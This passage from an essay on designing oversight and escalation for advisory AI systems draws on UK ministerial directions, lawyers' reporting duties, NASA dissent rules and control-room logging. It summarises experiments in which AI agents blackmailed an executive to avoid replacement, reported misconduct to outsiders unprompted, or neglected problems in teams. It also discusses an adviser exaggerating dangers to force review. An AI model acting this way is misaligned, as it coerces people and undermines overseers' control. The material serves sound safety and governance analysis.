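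The total number of directions is a poor measure of how often ministers rejected advice. Pocklington wanted the minister to sign, and Chisholm came close to drafting the reasons for signing. In both cases the direction moved responsibility from an official constrained by the rules to a minister who could consider more factors. The total also misses advice that was rejected without officials requesting a direction. Prospect's *No minister* notes that a request may damage the career of the permanent secretary who makes it, while ministers rarely suffer even when the direction turns out to be a mistake. Skilful officials may also talk a minister out of a bad plan before anyone writes a letter.

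Durrant's main worry is that each direction gets less attention when there are many. In a normal year MPs might look closely at two or three. In 2020 they had 19, several covering billions of pounds, while also dealing with the rest of the pandemic. The same would happen in a control room that sent every rejected recommendation to a manager.

A minister's signature does not improve the decision either. In May 2020, before the government launched its "bounce back" loans for small firms, officials warned that the risks to regularity and propriety were "very high", as Civil Service World's *Business secretary overrules value-for-money concerns with ministerial directions for coronavirus schemes* reported. The minister directed them to proceed. The department later estimated that it had lost billions of pounds to fraud. The loans may still have been right, since they kept firms in business, but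 the letters let people judge the minister by what officials had said at the time.

### Northern Ireland's unread letters

Northern Ireland uses the same procedure with an extra safeguard. After a minister signs a direction, the official needs a second approval before spending the money. The finance minister gives this approval unless the decision affects several departments, in which case the whole Executive, the region's power-sharing government, must give it. In very urgent cases, the First Minister and deputy First Minister can give it jointly.

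Ministers issued more directions in Northern Ireland than in England, even though directions in Northern Ireland needed two signatures. The Northern Ireland Audit Office found that ministers there issued 69 between January 2020 and October 2022, about two a month, covering about £1.9 billion. Of these, 51 arose from the pandemic. Officials cited value for money 56 times. Ministers in England, with far larger budgets, issued 26 directions in the same period. The auditor could not explain the gap and recommended that the finance department investigate it.

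According to the auditor, an official who asks for a direction may be showing strength by upholding the rules against pressure, or may be avoiding risk by passing the blame for a doubtful scheme to someone else. An AI system could easily develop the second habit. If its developers penalise it whenever a recommendation turns out badly, it will learn to object to everything, and its objections will no longer be informative.

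The review of directions then broke down. The Executive collapsed in February 2022, and after the May election the Assembly could not agree on a Speaker, so it had no committees. By the time the auditor reported in 2023, no public accounts committee had examined the latest 14 directions. Because the departments had no agreed budget, eight of these were issued on the ground of "affordability", which the region's rules did not include. Caretaker ministers could still sign orders until 28 October 2022, so for several months they could overrule officials with no committee to review their decisions.

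Until then the committee had found no direction that a minister issued improperly. But departments sometimes sent the auditor their papers late or incomplete, even though they had four weeks to send them. A utility that records every overruled recommendation has the same weakness unless it gives someone the time and the duty to read the records.

### Directions since the pandemic

The Institute for Government counted 104 ministerial directions between 1990 and April 2024, about a quarter of them from 2020 to 2022. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has entries for every year from 2018 to 2026 and none for 2011 to 2014, but it lists only what departments have published. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury minister Murray (2026) replied in *Ministerial Powers* that the government does not publish that information,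 so any public total is a minimum. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Finance's *List of Ministerial Directions from 2007* (2026) covers only directions that the public accounts committee has discussed. HM Treasury revised its rulebook, *Managing public money*, in August 2026, but the update notes suggest that it did not change the chapter on directions.

One instructive recent case is British Steel, whose Chinese owner planned in April 2025 to shut the last two blast furnaces in Britain, at Scunthorpe. A furnace that cools down may never restart, so Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed a law that day allowing the government to take control. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) describes the accompanying letters. The accounting officer, Gareth Davies, agreed with the intervention but could not vouch for its value or feasibility, since nobody knew the plant's running costs, whether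 raw materials would arrive, or what the owner might do first. Davies stressed that this lack of evidence did not mean the plan was bad.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Accounting Officer Assessment* did find that the plan met the standards of regularity and propriety. The new law would supply the legal basis, and lawyers thought a national security exemption would cover the subsidy. The business secretary signed the direction, *Maintaining operation of British Steel's blast furnaces* (2025), the same day, and the department published the letters on 29 April.

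The cost that Davies could not estimate is now partly known. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) puts spending at £377 million by 31 January 2026, or about £1.3 million a day. The House of Commons' *Government's intervention in British Steel* (2026) records a June 2026 hearing at which MPs questioned the department's interim permanent secretary. The system worked as intended in this case. The official objected within hours, the minister acted before the furnaces cooled, and the auditor and Parliament examined the result over the next fourteen months.

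Ministers also use directions in smaller, more unusual cases. In September 2025 a cyber-attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and the head of the government's export credit agency reported that a loan guarantee for the company fell outside the agency's usual risk limits. The minister, Kyle, ordered the guarantee a day later in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (2025). The letters appeared online a month later on the page *Government supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee* (2025).

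In February 2026 Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, needed a decision on severance pay, reportedly about £260,000, for Chris Wormald, the departing head of the civil service. Wormald's job included managing permanent secretaries, so Little's approval might have looked like a favour, according to *PM green lights six-figure payout for Chris Wormald* in Civil Service World. The Prime Minister approved the payment within the day (Starmer, 2026). An adviser with a conflict of interest can therefore use the procedure to hand a decision to someone else. An AI system that helps decide whether to renew its own supplier's contract would have a similar reason to do so.

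Legal advice to ministers works differently. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, a letter sent to all ministers in September 2026, says they may act against a warning of high legal risk as long as a tenable legal argument exists. A minister who does so has rejected a lawyer's caution, but no one has to request a direction or publish a letter unless the plan also fails one of the four spending standards.

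### Lawyers who must go over a client's head

Once a minister signs a written direction, the official must obey, and the argument ends. American company lawyers, however, have a duty to keep arguing if an executive is about to do the company serious harm by breaking the law. Their client is the company, and the executive who instructs them only represents it, so a lawyer who just complies fails the client.

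Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct expresses this duty. The model rules are binding only in states that adopt them, and states have adopted different versions. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed because of accounting fraud, Congress added a federal duty in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The federal duty applies to lawyers who represent public companies before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and wrote the detailed rules.

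Rule 1.13 applies when the lawyer *knows* of the misconduct, so a lawyer can avoid the duty by not asking questions. The duty under the SEC's rules starts earlier, when credible evidence makes it unreasonable for a competent lawyer to dismiss the likelihood of a serious violation. Both duties cover inaction to some extent. Rule 1.13 expressly includes an officer who "refuses to act", so it covers the case that the British procedure misses.

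A lawyer can normally take a concern only as high as the company's board. If the board fails to act, Rule 1.13 permits the lawyer to reveal confidential information, but only when the conduct is clearly illegal and is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. The SEC's rules similarly allow, but do not require, a lawyer to inform the SEC in some circumstances. The SEC had proposed requiring outside lawyers to resign and tell it that they had done so, known as a "noisy withdrawal". Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

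This objection applies to AI advisers too. If operators believe that a system reports everything they type, they will stop telling it about their doubts and mistakes, and its advice will get worse. A narrow, published reporting rule discourages candour less than a broad one, because people can see in advance what would be reported.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's process grew out of two accidents in which engineers' warnings did not reach the people who needed them. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold might stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven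 people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision had never heard about the engineers' objection.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email strongly objecting to the decision but never sent it. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and line of command, so that the response to an engineer's objection would not depend on a project manager with a schedule to keep.

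Under NASA's later rules for space flight projects, anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The person who disagrees makes that choice, which matters because a manager who could reject a dissent as unimportant would control the process. Where appropriate, the two sides then write a joint memorandum with the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. Such a rule might have brought a Thiokol engineer's objection to the officials who gave the final approval in 1986, if it had applied to contractors and someone had been willing to use it.

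| | Rule 1.13 | SEC rules | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Lawyer knows of a violation likely to injure the company substantially | Lawyer has credible evidence of a material violation | Anyone judges that a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for review |
| **Route** | Higher authority, up to the board if necessary | Chief legal officer or chief executive, then independent directors or the full board | Next level of management, then upwards as far as NASA's Administrator |
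| **Deadline** | None fixed | Report at once; company responds within a "reasonable time" | "Timely" review; spoken dissent allowed when urgent |
| **Protection** | Lawyer dismissed for reporting must make sure that the board knows | Dismissed lawyer may tell the board; the Act separately bars retaliation against employees who report fraud | Written answer and a right of appeal; federal whistleblower law covers retaliation |
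| **Does work stop?** | No, but the lawyer may not assist a crime or fraud | No, with the same limit on the lawyer's help | Preferably, but the manager may proceed at risk and inform superiors |

In most disputes at NASA, the project manager can carry on, which keeps a single dissenter from halting a project. But when a decision leaves a risk to human life, the manager cannot carry on unless the independent technical authorities agree that the risk is acceptable and the people who will bear it, such as the crew, consent.

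None of the three sets a limit in hours or minutes. That is tolerable for a fraud that unfolds over months or a launch that can be delayed by a day, but a control room would need a specific time limit. If an AI system warned of a cascading failure at 4:00 pm and nobody responded by 4:05, ordinary software could alert the shift manager, leaving 25 minutes of the 30-minute allowance. The operator could still act throughout. Such a rule would cover both open refusal and unanswered advice, the form rejection took at FirstEnergy.

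Protections for advisers are harder to apply to AI, because every scheme in the table assumes an adviser who can lose a job. An AI system's owner can retrain it instead. The equivalent of a dismissed lawyer's report to the board would be a rule requiring anyone who changes how readily the system objects to tell the people who receive its escalations.

### Giving an AI system somewhere to object

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should act when it disagrees with its instructions. It may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It should not use deception or sabotage, do deliberately poor work, or resist being shut down. It may also report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has given it one for that kind of concern.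 Anthropic says some models working inside the company already have such a channel.

For now the company wants Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. This is stricter than the rule for company lawyers, who may report to outsiders in extreme cases. The difference is reasonable. A lawyer usually knows the client, can check a suspicion over several weeks and faces professional discipline for a reckless disclosure. A model may see only a few documents, which someone could have forged to provoke a report. The same model also runs in many conversations at once, so even a low error rate would produce many false accusations.

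Anthropic also wants an AI to raise objections early where possible. A surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through, because a half-finished job can be worse than finishing or never starting. This is less of a problem for an adviser in a control room, which has no task of its own to abandon. But it could do similar harm if it stopped helping after the operator had rejected its first recommendation and begun another plan.

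#### Experiments with a reporting channel

In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested whether models will use a legitimate channel. The study reused a scenario in which Anthropic researchers had found models willing to blackmail people. An AI agent handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive intends to replace it and is having an affair, which the agent could threaten to reveal. Gomez ran 66,600 trials across ten models.

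Without any countermeasure, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.73% of trials. Gomez then gave them an escalation channel, run by people outside the executive's control, which guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell to 1.21%, and adding an email bulletin about the company's compliance rules lowered it to 0.85%.

That is a large effect for a simple measure, and it suggests that some of the models' bad behaviour came from having no acceptable way to object. But the study used one family of invented situations, and newer models may respond differently. The channel also offered the agent a delay to its own replacement, which it was apparently trying to get. An advisory-only system would have a weaker channel that only passed on the model's objection while the decision went ahead, and the result cannot show that models would be content with that.

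*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) describes tests in which agents came across staged evidence of misconduct while doing another task. Some models reported it to outsiders without being told to, at rates that varied widely between model families. Prompts urging the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. The rate fell when the task was more complex, and also when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it more obvious things to do instead. A developer who tells an adviser to "do the right thing" but gives it no procedure may therefore be encouraging it to invent one.

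#### Who objects in a team

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams, where an objection can go unraised even when each member would have raised it alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied software and consulting tasks on which teams behaved less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected the problems they came across.

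Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. This fits what happened among people at Davis-Besse, where nobody took over the emergency procedure when the person reading it left. More conversation would not have fixed that, because the procedure needed to be someone's job.

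A utility might have one AI agent forecasting demand, another simulating line failures and a third drafting recommendations. An agent assigned as safety lead checks whether the draft leaves out a danger the simulator found. The lead may share a model, and therefore a blind spot, with the agents it checks, so its warnings must reach a person, and the drafting agent should not edit them first.

### Whether escalation gives the adviser power

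An AI system that can escalate whenever it chooses has some of the power that an advisory-only role is supposed to withhold. It can choose which superior to approach, when, and how to describe the operator's conduct, and it can wear people down by objecting repeatedly. Operators who expect a call from the manager every time they reject its advice may give in, which lets the system determine the outcome without acting directly. Anthropic's constitution recognises a version of this problem. It warns that even refusals can be unsafe if a model uses them as leverage, and says a model should object in order to stay out of something, not to steer the outcome.

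The channel in Gomez's experiment guaranteed a pause, so an agent could delay a decision just by complaining about it. That may be acceptable in an office, but on the grid the overload would continue through a half-hour pause, so a system with the right to call one could cause a blackout.

The value of escalation also depends on how sound the recommendations are. The discerning operator in the earlier example rejected 45 of 900 sound recommendations and 60 of 100 unsound ones, and chose correctly half the time after a rejection. That operator made about 908 right decisions, 855 by following sound advice and about 53 after rejecting advice. If every rejection went to a manager, the operator would have been right to reject the advice in 57% of the cases. A manager who always backed the machine would lose the benefit of those correct rejections and reduce the total to 900, because only the sound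 recommendations would lead to right decisions. A manager exactly as discerning as the operator, judging each case afresh, would restore about 43 of the sound recommendations but also 24 of the unsound ones. The total would then be about 917 right decisions, a gain of about nine, and the manager would have been interrupted 105 times.

The Kenyan clinics would benefit much more from the same rule. The panel judged the advice sound in 206 (89%) of the 232 red alerts that officers ignored completely, so a senior clinician who reviewed those alerts would mostly find good advice that had been ignored. An organisation therefore needs to know which mistake its people tend to make before it decides how much to escalate, and few have measured this.

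Most of the added power comes from the adviser's freedom to choose which rejections to send to a manager, and an organisation can remove that freedom but keep the channel. It can write down in advance which rejections go to a manager, such as any refusal to act on a predicted cascade, and have ordinary software send them. The manager should receive both the recommendation and the operator's reason for rejecting it, much as NASA's joint memorandum sets out both positions. The software should send each recommendation only once. The operator's decision should stand unless another named person changes it.

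A system that knows what triggers a review can still influence the outcome by exaggerating a danger to cause a review or understating one to avoid it. The trigger should therefore depend, where possible, on something the system doesn't produce, such as measured flows or a separate simulation. This will miss dangers that only the system has noticed. A utility could let the system flag a few of those each month, and stop allowing this if the flags proved worthless.

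Paperwork can also bias decisions. If rejecting advice means writing an explanation and answering to a manager, while accepting it takes one click, a tired operator will accept. British ministers face a similar imbalance, since a letter is published only when they overrule an official, but unlike operators, they have staff to draft their replies and political reasons to persist. Asking for a one-line reason whether the operator accepts or rejects the advice would even out the effort, and managers could review a random sample of accepted recommendations along with the rejected ones.

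## Technical separation and the record of advice

An operator's right to reject advice means little if the AI system can reach the circuit breakers anyway, so engineers have to build the system without that access. They also have to prevent anyone from rewriting the operator's recorded reason for a rejection after a blackout, because a record that can be changed is of little use.

### Keeping the adviser away from the controls

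*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes that any component that can make things up, such as a language model, may influence which action people consider but never which action the system executes. The rule grew out of a product Wu led at Apple that let sales staff ask about company data in ordinary language. A language model helped interpret the question and worded the reply, while ordinary software calculated every figure from a few thousand question templates. Wu offers the extension from figures to actions as a hypothesis and has not built such a system.

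In the control room, applying the rule starts with letting the AI system read data but not change it. Some industrial sites use a one-way link, with only a transmitter on the control side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever software the receiving side runs. The AI system should also work from its own copy of the grid model. If it could edit the model behind the operators' displays, it could change what they see, and so what they do, without operating a breaker itself.

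The system should also hold no password, key or account that lets it change anything outside itself, including protective equipment settings, alarm limits, repair schedules and staff email. An adviser that could postpone a repair, or write to a substation in the operator's name, would already have some discretionary authority.

The program that displays an advisory AI's answers should show them as plain text and do nothing else with them, because other software can easily treat text as a command. If the display is a web page and an answer contains the address of an image, the browser may fetch the image and in doing so send data to an outside computer. A spreadsheet may run a formula that it finds in an answer.

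Finally, the operator needs a separate way to carry out the decision, with its own console, a personal login, and control software that checks every order the same way, whether the AI system or a colleague suggested it. A good test is to switch off the AI system during an exercise and see whether the operators can still cut off the district, because if they can't, they were depending on the system for more than advice.

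### Outputs that are almost actions

Suppose the AI system fills in a switching order that lists fourteen breakers, and the operator only has to sign it. The system still has no credentials, but it has chosen every breaker, and a tired operator may sign the order as readily as they would click "approve". A script to paste into the control software is worse, because forty lines of code for cutting power to a district could include one that raises an alarm limit, and the operator who pastes the script would run that line with their own credentials.

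To reduce mistakes in manual switching, engineers could write the plans in advance and store them in the control software. The AI system would then recommend "District 4, whole", and the operator would open that plan at the other console. This follows Wu's design, in which each confirmed request leads to exactly one action and the software rejects any request it has no plan for instead of attempting something similar. Unlike the oracle that can only answer from a short list, the adviser can explain its recommendation at whatever length the operator needs. A long explanation can still mislead the operator, though it can't alter the stored plan.

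Wu acknowledges that people may still confirm a request carelessly and that a mistake in a template stays hidden. If a hospital has moved to a different circuit since the engineers wrote the plan for District 4, every use of the plan will cut off the hospital. The confirmation screen should therefore use current records to describe the effects in terms the operator can judge, such as the number of households and any hospitals affected. Wu warns that a confirmation that omits an essential detail is worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

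Wu also recommends the design only where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. That condition may not hold at ten past four, when the library might not contain the remedy the operator needs. Operators must still be able to switch by hand.

### What the log records

This invented entry from an attribution log covers the hot afternoon in the control room.

| Field | What it records | Example |
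|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, and who or what asked | Automatic check, 16:10: "Would losing any one line overload another?" |
| Data seen | Measurements and grid model, with their times | Readings from 16:09; grid model from 09:00, line 7 out for repairs; no data on spare generation |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and settings | Adviser 3.2, instructions of 14 June |
| Answer | Full text as displayed | "Cut off District 4 now: 40,000 households, 120 megawatts" |
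| Grounds and confidence | Evidence that someone can check, and the stated probability | Simulation 8841: if line 12 fails, line 15 carries 118% of its limit; 90% confident |
| Time shown | When the answer reached the screen | 16:11 |
| Reader | Named person | Ana Reyes, shift operator |
| Decision | What the reader chose, and when | 16:16: cut off half the district (60 megawatts); ask Riverside power station for 60 more |
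| Reason for rejection | The reader's own words | "Riverside can raise output within ten minutes" |
| Outcome | What happened, and how anyone knows | 16:27: line 15 would carry 97% if line 12 failed; 20,000 households without power for 70 minutes; neither line failed |

The advice in this entry did not mention the Riverside power station. The log lists the data the system had, so an investigator can see that engineers had not given it any figures for spare generation. If they had, the omission would point to a fault in the adviser, or to manipulation.

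The grounds should refer to something a person can run again, such as simulation 8841, because a language model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The stated confidence becomes useful once there are many entries. If the system was 90% confident in each of 200 recommendations, about 180 should have been sound. If only 150 were, the operators need to know that its stated confidence is too high.

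The outcome is the hardest field to fill in. Neither line failed that afternoon, but they probably would not have failed even if Reyes had done nothing, because most threatened failures never happen. Engineers should therefore simulate the rejected options afterwards and add the results to the record, marked as estimates.

Most existing logs record only the machine's side of the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough for high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. It proposes also logging who owned the final decision, when authority changed hands, and how the system's actual role compared with its declared one. The first addition has a human precedent in aviation, where American airline dispatchers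 must have a pilot's decision recorded in some emergencies.

### Making changes to the log visible

A utility facing a lawsuit has a motive to alter its log. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, finding another text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

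Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. If Eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry n is hₙ = H(Eₙ, hₙ₋₁), so it also depends on every earlier entry. Suppose the advice to Reyes is entry 311 and its fingerprint, which entry 312 stores, is 7c1e (real ones are much longer). If a manager later changes "40,000" to "20,000" in entry 311, its fingerprint might become 09b4, which doesn't match the 7c1e stored in entry 312. The manager could replace the fingerprint stored in entry 312, but that would change entry 312's own fingerprint, which would then not match the one stored in entry 313.

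Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by altering an entry and quickly recalculating every later one. Deleting the last few entries also leaves an unbroken chain. The utility therefore has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, such as the regulator. The outsider cannot read the log from a fingerprint, but can check later that the log still produces it. If the utility sends one every minute, nobody can secretly rewrite anything more than about a minute old.

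Since nobody may edit an old entry, the software adds the decision and the outcome as new entries that refer back to the advice. Corrections work the same way. The table for Reyes therefore combines several entries from the chain. Unanswered advice is also easy to spot because no decision follows it.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry is true. Reyes could type a false reason, and the chain would preserve it unchanged. The chain also cannot reveal advice that never entered the log, for instance because an operator consulted a chatbot on a private phone or used a test terminal not connected to the log. Recordings of control-room conversations and the breakers' own timestamps can expose some of these gaps.

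The software should write the advice to the log before displaying it. If it displays the advice first, a crash can leave an operator acting on a recommendation that has no record, and a dishonest manager can wait to see how things turn out before deciding whether to save it. Writing first can produce a record of advice that never reached the screen, but a second entry confirming the display would show which advice did. If the log fails, refusing to display anything until it works again could withhold a warning of a regional blackout. It would be safer for the software to switch to a spare log and, if that fails too, to display the advice with a clear notice that nothing is recording it.

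### European logging rules

European law will soon require part of this record. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It lists none for a grid adviser, so a utility might comply with a log that didn't show who read the advice or the reason for any decision.

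IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in published advice that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversaw a system. It says proof requires a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Article 19, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for organisations that use the system. Six months is short for investigating a serious accident. The joint American and Canadian task force took nearly eight months to publish its final report on the August 2003 blackout. The record may also be split between two companies, with the supplier holding the questions and answers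 and the utility holding the decisions, so their contract should specify who keeps what, and for how long.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), all three articles and Article 14 take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned utility that installs an adviser in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the logging rules if the design stays much the same.

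The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a grid adviser counts as high-risk. The definition excludes systems used solely for user assistance unrelated to safety, but includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier would find it hard to defend describing a system that recommends blackouts as mere assistance.

Technical standards should eventually supply the details. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers what logs must be able to do and how to organise the information in them. A European counterpart, EN 18229-1, is written with the AI Act in mind. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that neither was finished in June 2026, though the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one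 was out for comment.

### How a record changes decisions

The log that helps investigators can also help a lawyer show that someone ignored a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as mock jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of the case, but the share of jurors who sided with the patient varied. It was just over 56% when no AI was involved, half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the AI system had found it.

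*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. American adults rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added two German groups. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

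The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

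In the 2020 study, the doctor lost 1.22 points for disagreeing with the AI system at either dose, but only 0.68 for giving the unusual dose. The mock jurors gave more weight to the system's advice than to standard practice. By 2023 the American penalty for disagreeing had shrunk to 0.42. The overall pattern survived, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but it was only about a third as strong. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes. The German doctors were hardest on a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the system's advice, but there were only 248 of them.

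None of these mock jurors heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, and all the cases were medical. The size of the penalty in a real court is therefore uncertain.

#### Following advice for protection

Even a modest penalty for rejecting advice can distort decisions. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of blame if harm occurs. Suppose a grid operator thinks that following a recommendation would cause serious harm 12 times in 100, and rejecting it 10 times in 100, so rejecting it is better for the public. Suppose also that, as in the brain-bleed case, juries blame half of those who made the same mistake as the machine and three quarters of those who went against correct advice. Following the recommendation then leads to blame 6 times in 100, and rejecting it 7.5 times, so the operator is personally safer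 following it. With these rates of blame, that remains true until following the recommendation is one and a half times as likely to cause harm as rejecting it.

Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says much the same about doctors in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients face unnecessary tests and worry as a result. However, the experiments measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behaviour. The Kenyan clinical officers ignored plenty of sound advice that was on record, so fear of blame doesn't always make clinicians follow advice.

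#### Not asking at all

A person can also avoid the penalty by never consulting the AI system. Suppose a radiologist would stick to a mistaken reading whatever the system found. By Brown University's figures, this radiologist would face blame about 56% of the time without the system, 75% of the time if the system caught the mistake, and 50% of the time if it didn't. Consulting the system would therefore increase the radiologist's risk of blame if the system caught more than about a quarter of such mistakes.

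Most doctors would sometimes change their minds after seeing the advice, and the harm they avoided would never reach a court. The temptation not to ask is strongest for people who are sure of their own judgement, and they may also be the people who most need a second opinion. If ordinary software sends the safety questions to the grid AI every five minutes, the operator gets the advice, and the log records it, whether or not the operator wants it.

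### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for a complex system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

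One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on their control panel, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators for the mistake. A record of their actions would make them look careless unless it also included what the panel displayed.

An advisory-only role could easily produce such a scapegoat, because a named person always makes the decision. If a recommendation reaches Reyes with two minutes left, the log will show Reyes's name, the time and a choice that turned out badly. The utility should therefore also log how many minutes remained, which other alarms were active, how many staff were on shift, and which managers approved the adviser and set the staffing. Those managers should answer for a decision that nobody could have made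 properly in the time available.

Companies may also try to shift blame onto the machine. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

### Recording the person's view first

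One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as Penda Health's clinicians do. Penn State describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI system's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist without AI, though the two studies used different participants.

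The second radiologist had also looked at the scan twice, so jurors may have been rewarding extra care rather than the order of events. Reading twice is better supported as a way to protect radiologists' judgement. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, says that a mistaken AI system can lead radiologists into errors on scans they had read correctly without it. Bernstein accepts that reading every scan twice takes longer and leaves each radiology practice to decide whether the extra time is justified.

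In the control room, the software could show the warning separately, before the recommendation. At 16:10 Reyes would see that losing line 12 would overload line 15, and would tap "cut", "wait" or "unsure". The recommendation would appear after the tap, or after 20 seconds without one, so this step would delay the advice by at most 20 seconds of the 30 minutes.

The extra field would also help the utility measure what the adviser contributes. Suppose that over a year the advice led operators to correct 40 mistaken first views and abandon 15 sound ones. The adviser would be doing more good than harm, and engineers could study what the 15 cases had in common. But operators who have written down a first view may defend it against better advice. The log would also show who gave up a correct view because of the machine, and jurors might judge that person harshly.

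Publishing the adviser's error rate is another remedy. Brown University reports that mock jurors considered a case in which both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleeding. Telling them how often the system's "nothing abnormal" results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. A utility could include the rate in every log entry, so anyone later judging Reyes would see it beside the recommendation. The rate would have to be measured in emergencies or realistic exercises, not in routine operation.

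## Decisions that cannot wait

Asking Reyes for a first view delays the recommendation by at most 20 seconds. Checking the recommendation properly takes minutes, and line 12 may fail in the meantime. A *time-critical decision* is one that someone must make before anyone can check the basis for the advice. Reyes can follow the advice unchecked, or accept some delay and check as much as possible. A person operates the breakers either way, so how long to check in an emergency is a separate question from whether to let the AI system act.

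### When checking is worth the delay

The answer depends on seven quantities, and the values below are invented. Losses are in thousands of household-hours without power, so a loss of 1,000 could mean 250,000 households losing power for four hours.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 0.05 |
| c | Share of wrong advice that the operator catches | 0.6 |
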